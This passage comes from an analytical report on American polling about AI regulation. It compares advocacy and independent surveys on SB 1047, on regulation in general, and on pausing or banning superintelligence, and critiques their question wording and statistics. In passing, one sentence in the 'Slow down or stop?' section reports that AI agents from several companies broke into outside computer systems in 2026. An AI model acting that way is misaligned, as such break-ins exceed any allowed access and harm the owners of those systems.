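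AIPI wrote in its headline that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, which is correct for the first question. The ratio fell to 1.9 for the second question and 1.5 for the third. AIPI reported all three results in the same release.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that sided with the bill's supporters, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", a term for research that opponents design together. The label is fair, but Ball represented only one kind of opponent. The Chamber's main concern was jobs and investment leaving California, which the joint description of the bill didn't mention. Ball's warning about concentrated power also seems to have had limited appeal, since 54% of respondents worried more about bad actors using AI, and 31% worried more about power in the hands of large technology companies.

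Ball's comments after the veto suggest he accepted that the public was wary of AI. He warned the AI safety movement against joining unions and other critics in a broad campaign against AI, but admitted that "given public sentiment about AI" this might be the easiest path. He preferred to split the bill into smaller questions, such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protection. On a Lawfare podcast he called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry".

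Ball also wrote that some supporters of SB 1047 didn't believe in catastrophic risk but backed the bill because they disliked AI and welcomed anything that hurt it. If many voters felt the same way, the 62% would reflect real support for restraining AI but would be weaker evidence that they wanted this particular bill.

### What the 55-point gap measures

Net support was +37 in the joint poll and −18 in the Chamber's, a gap of 55 points. The polls were a month apart, one before the bill was amended and one after, so some of that gap could in principle reflect changes in the bill or in public opinion.

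AIPI's early August poll is a better match for the Chamber's. Both were online surveys of about 1,000 Californians, and in both cases the Frontier Model Division was still in the bill. AIPI's lead of 40 points makes the gap 58 points. If s is the share who support the bill, o the share who oppose it and n the effective sample size, the margin of error for net support is

margin = 1.96 × √( (s + o − (s − o)²) / n )

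AIPI's published margin of error implies an effective sample of about 400, and the Chamber's implies 1,005. Combining the two gives a margin of about ±10 points for the gap between the polls, so chance can't explain it. Support is also unlikely to have fallen by tens of points in four days in August.

The polls also differed in other ways. The Chamber interviewed likely voters and offered "neutral" as an answer, while AIPI interviewed voters in general and usually offered "not sure". The firms may have used different panels, and the Chamber asked its questions about jobs first. Nobody tested the two wordings on random halves of one sample, so the exact effect of the bill's description is unknown. But the other differences seem unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

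The preamble to the Chamber's question was both one-sided and inaccurate, and the polls can't separate the effects of those two flaws. The one-sided question in the national YouGov poll gave the bill a 66-point lead, 29 points more than in the joint poll. The Chamber's question produced a margin 55 points less favorable to the bill than the joint poll's. Arguments against the bill may have been stronger than arguments for it, but a more likely reason for the larger shift is that the Chamber's pollster misdescribed the bill.

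The polls also got different answers on whether California should regulate AI at all. In the Chamber's survey, 51% thought policies for safe AI were best made at the federal level and 25% preferred the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI. These results don't necessarily conflict, because many people may prefer a national law but want a state law if there isn't one. The Chamber reported only the preference for federal action, which suited its campaign against a state bill.

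Many Californians probably had no settled view of SB 1047. In July, after reading arguments from both sides, 38% of respondents still couldn't say whether their representatives should vote for it. When AIPI asked respondents how a state legislator's support for the bill would affect their vote in the next election, 47% said it would make no difference.

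## Do independent pollsters also find majorities for regulation?

Pollsters with no campaign on AI find majorities for the same positions as advocacy groups do on almost every comparable question. If slanted questions had produced the advocacy groups' majorities, these pollsters should not have found them too. Their majorities are sometimes smaller than the advocates' and sometimes larger. On one question, whether the states or the federal government should take charge, an independent pollster got the opposite result from an advocacy group.

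Headlines about these polls often conflate worry about AI, a general wish for more regulation, and support for a specific measure such as safety testing. A person can worry about AI but expect regulators to make things worse, or be excited about it and still want companies to test it.

### Who counts as independent?

A poll counts as independent here if none of its funders were campaigning for or against AI laws. Pew Research Center takes no policy positions, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), and its main funder is its parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center belongs to the University of Pennsylvania, and Quinnipiac University runs its own poll. The AP-NORC Center is a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. All four draw respondents at random (Quinnipiac's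 interviewers dial random phone numbers), while AIPI recruits from web panels. Comparing their results with AIPI's therefore checks AIPI's samples as well as its questions.

YouGov's own surveys also count, as does its work for CBS News, but not its poll for Economic Security Project Action.

Gallup is a less clear case because it made its 2025 survey on AI with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. But a sponsor that worries about losing a race with China has little reason to want a poll to show majority support for rules that slow AI down, so any bias would probably have worked against the result Gallup got.

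Universities and news networks benefit from striking headlines, which gives them a motive to ask about human extinction, though not to get a particular answer.

### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. Less than two weeks earlier, AIPI had found 56% concerned and 18% excited. The 4-point difference in concern is within the combined margin of error. Concern led by more in Pew's poll (43 points) than in AIPI's (38), probably because Pew's middle answer attracted many people who would otherwise have said they were excited.

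Two random-sample polls also found that most adults think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September, 64% of 2,140 adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was unsure. People who might have told Pew they weren't sure seem to have chosen "about right" or "too slow" instead, so the "too fast" share was almost the same in both polls.

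Questions about catastrophe are much more sensitive to wording. In a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September 2026, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac put the combined 73% in its headline. But a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely, and the poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. When The Argument, a magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters about four months earlier, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Both figures can be accurate, but it is a serious misreading to quote the 73% as the share who expect a catastrophe.

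Distrust of the government can also be mistaken for support for regulation. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May whether US government policy would make sure AI is used in appropriate ways, and 67% said it probably or certainly would not. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Campaigners for strict new laws might well give these answers, but so might libertarians who think the government would regulate AI badly.

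### A general wish for more regulation

The most balanced of the general questions is Annenberg's, which lets people say whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount on AI so far. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, among 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March, 65% said too little, 8% too much and 26% about the right amount. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said too little. A second Annenberg survey, of 1,320 adults in June and July, found 68% saying too little, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

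The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by phone between 19 and 23 March, as Annenberg's first survey was finishing. It asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, "or not"; 74% said no and 13% said yes. The question had no "too much" or "about right" option, so people who thought the government was already doing too much had no obvious answer except "enough".

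The two polls had margins of error of ±3.5 and ±3.3 points, which combine to

√(3.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.8 points

The 9-point gap between Annenberg's 65% and Quinnipiac's 74% is unlikely to be due to chance. So pollsters that don't campaign on AI can differ from each other by more than many of them differ from AIPI.

Two other independent results are at opposite ends of this range. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* lists a Pew survey, published in April 2025, in which about six in ten adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. It also lists YouGov's own September 2024 survey about 40 industries, in which 72% wanted more regulation of AI, more than for any other industry. Public Citizen is a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, so it could easily have left out a poll that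 hurt its case.

Fox News asked registered voters in June 2026 how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 77% said extremely or very urgent. The question is a weaker measure of support for new rules, since someone who wants Congress to abolish state AI laws quickly could also call the matter urgent.

### Do Democrats and Republicans agree?

Independent pollsters find large partisan differences on the general questions, although a section of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 report is headed "Partisan differences are negligible". In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Quinnipiac's March figures were 88% and 59%. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

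Republican support is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Annenberg called the 65% support in its spring survey bipartisan because it included 53% of Republicans. The sample had about 510 Republicans, and after weighting, their margin of error is between 5 and 6 points, so the true share could have been slightly below half.

Part of the gap between the parties probably has little to do with AI. When pollsters ask whether "the government" has done enough, people may also be judging the president. In 2024, under President Biden, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, it was 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats.

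The parties are closer when the question doesn't mention what the government has done so far. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. AIPI's claim is therefore more defensible for specific safety rules than for regulation in general.

### Support for a named measure

Independent pollsters find some of the highest support for regulation when they ask about a specific measure. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Gallup reported in its summary of its 2025 survey that Americans preferred to maintain safety and security rules even if that meant slower development. Public Citizen puts the share at 80%. A smaller majority, 72%, thought independent experts should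 test AI products for safety.

The survey company Verasight found even more support in July 2026. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% backed federal authority to block a risky system.

These numbers are higher than the ones AIPI got from its fairer questions. When AIPI gave respondents arguments for and against three testing and review proposals in June 2026, support ranged from 59% to 71%. It would be odd to conclude that AIPI is biased against regulation. Quinnipiac mentioned one cost, slower development, and no argument that the standards might fail or entrench large companies. (The University of Maryland's programme, which does supply arguments, still found majorities for five proposals before Congress, according to University of Maryland (2025).)

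The independent questions have other faults that critics would complain about if AIPI had written them. Quinnipiac also asked how important it was for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI, and 91% called it very or somewhat important. "Guardrails" has the same vague appeal here as in AIPI's questions, and the question didn't ask respondents to accept any tradeoff. Quinnipiac's question about standards doesn't specify who would write them or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

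Gallup's most quoted figure is that 97% of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. This is almost useless for choosing a policy, because most opponents of new AI laws could agree with it and have in mind existing laws on fraud and defective products.

AP-NORC asked respondents to rate the importance of several goals separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, but the list did include goals that the AI industry favours. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half rated technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

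Agree/disagree statements can make the public look worried or hopeful, depending on which result a sponsor publicises. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. In that survey, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, but 52% also agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two statements are compatible, so these answers don't prove that people agreed carelessly. But a group that published only one of these results would mislead its readers.

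### Advocacy and independent questions side by side

The table pairs questions from advocacy groups with the closest independent ones. Two of the advocacy sponsors have not appeared earlier in this report. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) comes from a progressive campaign group and uses simple yes/no questions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a project that publishes both polls and advice on political messaging.

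The table also compares a July 2024 AIPI poll, reported by TIME, with an independent Fox News poll of registered voters, which Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the AIPI poll, voters chose between a careful approach to AI and racing to build it first. A positive gap means the advocacy group got the higher number.

| What it measures | Advocacy question | Independent question | Gap in points |
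|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: concerned about AI, not excited, 56% | Pew Research Center, June 2026: more concerned than excited, 52% | +4 |
| Worry about pace | AI Policy Institute, 2023: AI progress should go slower, not faster, 83% | Pew Research Center, February 2026: AI is advancing too quickly, 63% | +20 |
| General wish | AI Policy Institute, January 2024: government should do more to regulate AI, 77% | YouGov, September 2024: want more regulation of the AI industry, 72% | +5 |
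| General wish | Navigator Research, October 2026: want more regulation, 66% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: government has done too little, 68% | −2 |
| General wish | AI Policy Institute, July 2024: careful approach, not a race to be first, 75% | Fox News, December 2025: careful approach, not rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, 80% | −5 |
| General wish | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: serious risk of losing control, and Congress should ensure someone addresses it, 84% | AP-NORC, September 2026: highly important that government keeps AI under human control, about 80% | about +4 |
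| Named measure | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: guardrails, not "no regulation", 78% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: independent safety standards, even if AI slows, 86% | −8 |
| Named measure | Demand Progress, October 2025: companies must prove systems are safe before release, 76% | Gallup, 2025: independent experts should test AI for safety, 72% | +4 |
| Who regulates | Common Sense Media, May 2025: trust state and local leaders over politicians in Congress, 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026: states should take the lead, 15% | +38 |

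In seven of the nine pairs, the gap is 8 points or less, and in three of those the independent pollster got the higher number. The question wording differs within every pair, so a small gap can result from two larger effects that cancel out. Still, if advocacy sponsors were adding 20 or 30 points to their results, most of the gaps should be large, with the advocacy poll higher.

The different answer options explain the 20-point gap on pace. AIPI's 2023 question had no middle option, and 17% chose "faster". Pew also offered "about the right pace" and "not sure", which a combined 35% chose, and only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. If opinion was otherwise the same in both polls, AIPI's format moved about 20 of those 35 points into "slower" and 15 into "faster", exaggerating both the majority and the minority.

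### The question that reverses the result

Polls by Common Sense Media and Annenberg got opposite answers about whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Voters in the Common Sense Media poll trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one, according to Public Citizen. When Annenberg asked which should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure.

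Public Citizen's summary of the Common Sense Media poll contrasts "state and local leaders" with "politicians in Congress", a comparison that would favour the states on almost any issue. The questions also measure different things, since a voter can distrust Congress and still think one national law makes more sense than fifty state laws. Opinion could have moved in the nine months between the polls, but probably not by enough to reverse such a large lead.

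Annenberg's result supports part of what opponents of state AI laws have said. The California Chamber of Commerce's slanted 2024 poll found a similar preference for federal policy among Californians. But Annenberg asked who should lead, so its result doesn't show that the public wants federal law to override state laws. A federal government that leads can still let states add their own rules.

No independent poll described here found more opposition than support for further AI regulation. The closest contrary evidence is support for the technology itself. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI, and 52% supported industry funding for it. Half disagreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, while 27% agreed. Even ITIF, the think tank that attacked Blue Rose's questions, found majority support for one limit on AI. Public Citizen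 lists an ITIF poll from February 2026 in which 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

### What has changed since 2023?

Dreksler and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that public opinion research on AI lacked high-quality tracking studies, in which pollsters repeat the same question over several years. Pew's question about concern and excitement is one of the few with a long series of results, although Pew changed the wording slightly after 2021.

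| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. AIPI launched that August, so its polls and press releases can't have caused it. But people worried about catastrophe made other efforts during those months, including the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022, was also spreading then, and Pew's figures can't separate the two influences.

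The years after 2023 are a better test of Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust. Between 2024 and 2025, the Future of Life Institute's spending more than doubled, and Tallinn's support for AIPI increased more than tenfold. Over the same period, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%. But worry kept rising among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

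Other measures of pessimism rose. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%. The share who told Pew they expected job losses over the next 20 years also rose, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew's main question may have missed some of this rise in pessimism because people who already felt concerned could become more pessimistic without changing their answer.

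Support for regulation has also grown. YouGov's 72% in September 2024 was 15 points higher than in a similar survey a year earlier. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation rose by 6 points between December 2025 and October 2026.

This trend makes one of AIPI's older results look less accurate than the paired table suggests. AIPI found in January 2024 that 77% wanted the government to do more, 5 points above YouGov's figure from eight months later. If YouGov's figure rose steadily from 57% in September 2023, it would have been about 62% in January 2024:

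57 + 15 × (4/12) = 62

The gap would then be about 15 points instead of 5. This estimate is rough because opinion may not have risen steadily and YouGov asked about AI as one of 40 industries. It still leaves a majority for more regulation, but a noticeably smaller one than AIPI reported.

The same adjustment could help AIPI in the pair about racing China, because Fox News asked its question 17 months after AIPI asked a similar one. If the preference for caution also grew during those months, Fox News might have found no more than AIPI's 75% in July 2024.

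Opinion on a concrete local issue can change much faster than opinion on AI regulation in general. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than 3 points.

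## Does the public want AI slowed, paused or stopped?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, and when pollsters ask about a temporary pause on its own, supporters outnumber opponents. But far fewer people choose to stop AI when slowing it is also an option. The best-known poll result on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, combines people who want it banned forever with people who would allow it once it is shown to be safe.

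Campaigners and journalists often treat four different policies as one. Slower development lets companies keep building more powerful models, but at a reduced pace. A six-month pause stops some of that work until a fixed date. A halt until systems are shown to be safe has no set length. A permanent ban on superintelligence would continue even if researchers learned to control it. Safety testing, licensing and most of the other rules that large majorities support don't necessarily involve any of these four policies, so people who support those rules may still oppose a halt.

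### The six-month pause of 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the idea, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoting the signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported a six-month pause "on some kinds of AI development", 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure.

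YouGov had given respondents a reason to support the pause, from people who sounded like experts, and no reason to oppose it. A few days later, YouGov tested whether this mattered by randomly assigning 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, then wrote its own version and put it to 2,444 adults.

| Poll (April 2023) | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
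|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same, plus critics' objections | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders want a pause, others object | 51% | 25% | 24% |

In the second YouGov poll, removing the mention of the letter lowered support by 4 points, and mentioning the critics lowered it by 1. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about ±7.5 points. The experiment can't rule out a 10-point effect, though a 20-point effect is very unlikely.

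The biggest drop between YouGov's results was on an identically worded question. Support for the pause fell from 69% to 61% in about a week, which is more than chance would normally produce. The first poll was taken days after the letter came out. In the second, YouGov asked about human extinction before the pause, which should have raised support if it had any effect. The most likely explanation is that news about the letter had faded, so a poll taken in the week of a big story can overstate lasting support about as much as a slanted preamble can. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the group later extended, reports that in June YouGov found 56% for a six-month pause and 20% against.

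Rethink Priorities made two changes to put less pressure on respondents to agree. It wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of giving the impressive number of signers. It also attributed the objections to "other technology leaders" rather than YouGov's "critics", which makes the objectors sound as well informed as the signers.

Support was 9 points lower and opposition 5 points higher in Rethink Priorities' poll than in YouGov's version that included critics. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, but this explains little of the change, because the share of people who took no side rose by only 4 points. The new wording and the different sample are both plausible causes. Rethink Priorities used a different online panel and adjusted the results with a statistical model that estimates opinion in each demographic group and combines the groups in proportion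 to their size. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda, but Rethink Priorities' estimate of support is the lowest of the five.

Regulation had 19 points more support than a pause in the same survey. When Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% of respondents said yes and 21% said no. Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was new to most respondents and that some of their answers might be "pseudo-opinions", its term for non-attitudes.

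AIPI's July 2023 poll showed a similar pattern. According to AI Impacts' list, 65% of voters wanted companies to demonstrate that advanced models were safe before releasing them, but 49% supported "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. The phrase "legally enforced" may have lowered support, since neither YouGov nor Rethink Priorities had asked whether a pause should be required by law.

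A complete ban had much less support. In March 2023 the research company Public First (not the campaign group Public First Action) asked about "banning new research into AI", which 24% called a good idea and 48% a bad one. In the same poll, 50% liked the idea of a new regulator for AI models and 23% didn't. Respondents clearly did not accept every restriction the pollster proposed.

### The Future of Life Institute's 64%

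Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults about two kinds of AI, and the Future of Life Institute published the results in the autumn of 2025. The survey defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as systems that would "significantly exceed the best human performance" at virtually all mental tasks.

The descriptions were fairly balanced. Bryson Gillette told respondents that building each kind of AI was controversial, with supporters expecting large benefits and critics warning of large risks. For superhuman AI only, it added that many researchers thought the step up from expert-level AI might take just months or weeks. That could alarm people, but it is also relevant to the decision.

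Respondents then chose how each technology should be developed. Bryson Gillette called people "not bought in" if they chose one of the first two answers below, and "bought in" if they chose normal business processes or development as quickly as possible.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
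| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| "Bought in" | 17% | 16% |

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights that 64% want superhuman AI never developed, or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Adding the 30% and the 34% together fairly measures how many people oppose building superhuman AI now, because both groups do. But the groups would disagree if it were proven safe and controllable, so the figure doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban.

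The institute's highlights state both halves of the sum. Further down, though, the article puts "(64%)" straight after the words about safety and control and mentions "never" afterwards, so a reader could easily think that the people who said "never" came on top of the 64%. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gave the two shares separately, which is clearer. (Transformer disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher.)

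The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, went further when the institute launched a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute, he complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and said that the institute had asked and the answer was no. But the institute had surveyed 2,000 Americans, and the largest group would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions.

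The institute's highlighted claim that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" is more misleading than the 64%. The 5% are those who chose "as quickly as possible". People who preferred normal business processes also accept roughly what happens now, and Bryson Gillette described everyone who was bought in as supporting development "under current conditions". By that count, 16% or 17% supported the status quo, which is still a small minority but about three times the share the institute reported.

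The survey also asked respondents to rate several general approaches to AI. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73%, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe by 64%. Respondents could support more than one approach, so at least 37% must have supported both (73 + 64 − 100). Someone might want a pause followed by slow development, but the ratings don't show which of these approaches respondents would pick over the other. An approach that Bryson Gillette summarised as "regulation like software" was also more popular than the pause.

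Some ratings suggest acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was that group's most popular approach, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

### Slow down or stop?

In September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into outside computer systems, two independent pollsters let people choose between stopping and slowing AI development. CBS News asked 2,051 adults what American AI companies should do about the speed of research and development. Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults a similar question about a week later. Hendrix gives the wording and results of both polls.

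| Answer | CBS News, 16–18 September | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared under a headline that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". The second half is right, since only 12% chose to stop. But 43% chose "slow down" and 44% chose the current pace or a faster one, so there is a majority for slowing down only if the 12% are included. Including them is reasonable, because someone who wants AI stopped would presumably prefer a slower pace to the current one. The Future of Life Institute could defend its 64% in the same way, as long as it used the figure only for the weaker claim.

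Quinnipiac probably found so many more people who wanted to stop mainly because it added the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" to the answers "stop" and "slow down" but not to the others. The phrase gave people a reason to choose caution, made stopping sound temporary, and implied that anyone who chose the current pace was willing to skip the evaluation. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems", which sound more dangerous than AI research in general. Events between the polls and the switch from online to telephone interviews may have contributed too.

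The sponsor of the poll that Semafor reported that month did have a stake in the result. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, identifies the sponsor as a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had by then lost his race for Congress. Bores had an obvious interest in a high number, but the poll found a smaller share of people saying AI was moving too fast than two later polls did. Half of its 1,502 registered voters said so, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's poll later in September and 71% of registered voters in YouGov's October poll for The Economist.

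In another poll that month, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it.

Because the question combined the two policies, nobody can tell how many of the 68% wanted the permanent ban. Some may have wanted only the pause and accepted the ban along with it. This group could be large, since only 30% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey thought superhuman AI should never be developed. The surveys were a year apart, though, and the break-ins of 2026 may have made a ban more popular.

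The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people is closer to what Bryson Gillette called expert-level AI, which just 17% of respondents wanted to ban forever.

Republicans' answers show how much the format matters. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans supported the combined pause and ban. In the CBS News poll, taken later the same month, only 41% wanted to slow AI down or stop it, although slowing down is a much milder policy. The two figures for Democrats were close, at 72% and 68%. Many Republicans seem willing to support a pause when the only alternative is to oppose it, but prefer the current pace when a pollster offers it as an answer.

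### Support by severity

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a self-funded survey of 1,509 adults about a proposal that falls between a short pause and a halt until AI is proven safe. The survey told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure.

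The table lists the policies roughly from mildest to most severe. The last column gives the share who opposed the policy or chose a different answer, and leaves out people who weren't sure.

| Policy | Poll | Alternatives offered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | CBS News, September 2026 | Current pace, speed up | 55% | 44% |
| Slow down | AIPI, July 2023 | Develop more quickly | 72% | 12% |
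| Six-month pause | YouGov, April 2023, no preamble | Oppose | 57% | 22% |
| Six-month pause | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Oppose, neutral | 51% | 25% |
| Legally enforced pause, no length given | AIPI, July 2023 | Oppose | 49% | 25% |
| Pause until stronger regulations exist | Verasight, summer 2025 | Oppose | 67% | 16% |
| Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Oppose, neutral | 64% | not given |
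| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Disagree | 82% | at most 18% |
| Stop building powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow down, current pace, move faster | 30% | 66% |
| Temporary pause and permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026 | Oppose | 68% | 25% |
| Never develop superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Only once safe, and other answers | 30% | 66% |
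| Stop AI development, no condition | CBS News, September 2026 | Slow down, current pace, speed up | 12% | 87% |
| Ban new research into AI | Public First, March 2023 | Bad idea | 24% | 48% |

Several open-ended halts have more support than a six-month pause, even though a halt until AI is proven safe could last far longer. This may be partly because the polls on open-ended halts are more recent and are often about smarter-than-human systems, not "some kinds of AI development". The conditions for ending a halt probably also raise support, because each one includes a reason for the policy.

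The alternatives a poll offers explain more of the variation in support. When people could only support or oppose a halt or pause, 49% to 82% supported it. When they could also choose something milder, such as slower development, 12% to 30% chose to stop AI or never build it. The exception is a ban on all AI research, which was unpopular in Public First's polling even when no milder option was offered.

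The AI Policy Institute's own poll shows the same thing. In June 2026, the institute had voters choose between pairs of policies. "No regulation" lost every time, even to a ban, but mandatory safety standards also beat a ban. An advocacy group that published only the first result could claim that the public wanted a ban. The institute published both, and together they suggest that voters tend to prefer a ban to no regulation but would rather have safety standards than a ban.

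### What "until proven safe" leaves out

A halt "until proven safe" appeals to people who disagree about how long it would last. Someone who expects proof next spring is agreeing to a short delay, and someone who thinks proof is impossible is agreeing to a permanent ban, but a pollster counts them together.

The conditions in these polls also differ in how hard they are to meet. Congress could meet Verasight's condition by passing a law. Quinnipiac's would be met once someone could evaluate safety, even if the results were bad. The Future of Life Institute's requires proof of safety, but doesn't specify who would judge the proof or how much risk would be acceptable. Quoting these figures as support for "a pause" hides these differences.

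Supporting a conditional halt is still a meaningful opinion. Governments require companies to prove new drugs are safe before selling them, and most people accept that this delays some treatments. But respondents can support a halt to AI without thinking about what it would delay.

Some pollsters mention a downside of slowing AI, but usually a vague one. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported by The Daily Beast, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred fast progress despite mistakes. Slower progress is easy to accept when the alternative is mistakes, and a company could satisfy the majority by being careful, without halting development.

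Bryson Gillette came closer to testing a trade-off by asking people to rate the benefits of AI as well as its risks. 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, yet 57% wanted it banned or halted until proven safe. At least 40% must have given both answers (83 + 57 − 100), so they had considered the medical benefits and still wanted a ban or halt. But the poll didn't ask them to choose between a cure and a halt, so they may have assumed that cures would arrive only slightly later.

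Opponents of a pause most often cite competition with China. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, 80% chose a careful approach even though the question mentioned China. But a careful approach could mean only better testing, which many opponents of a pause would accept.

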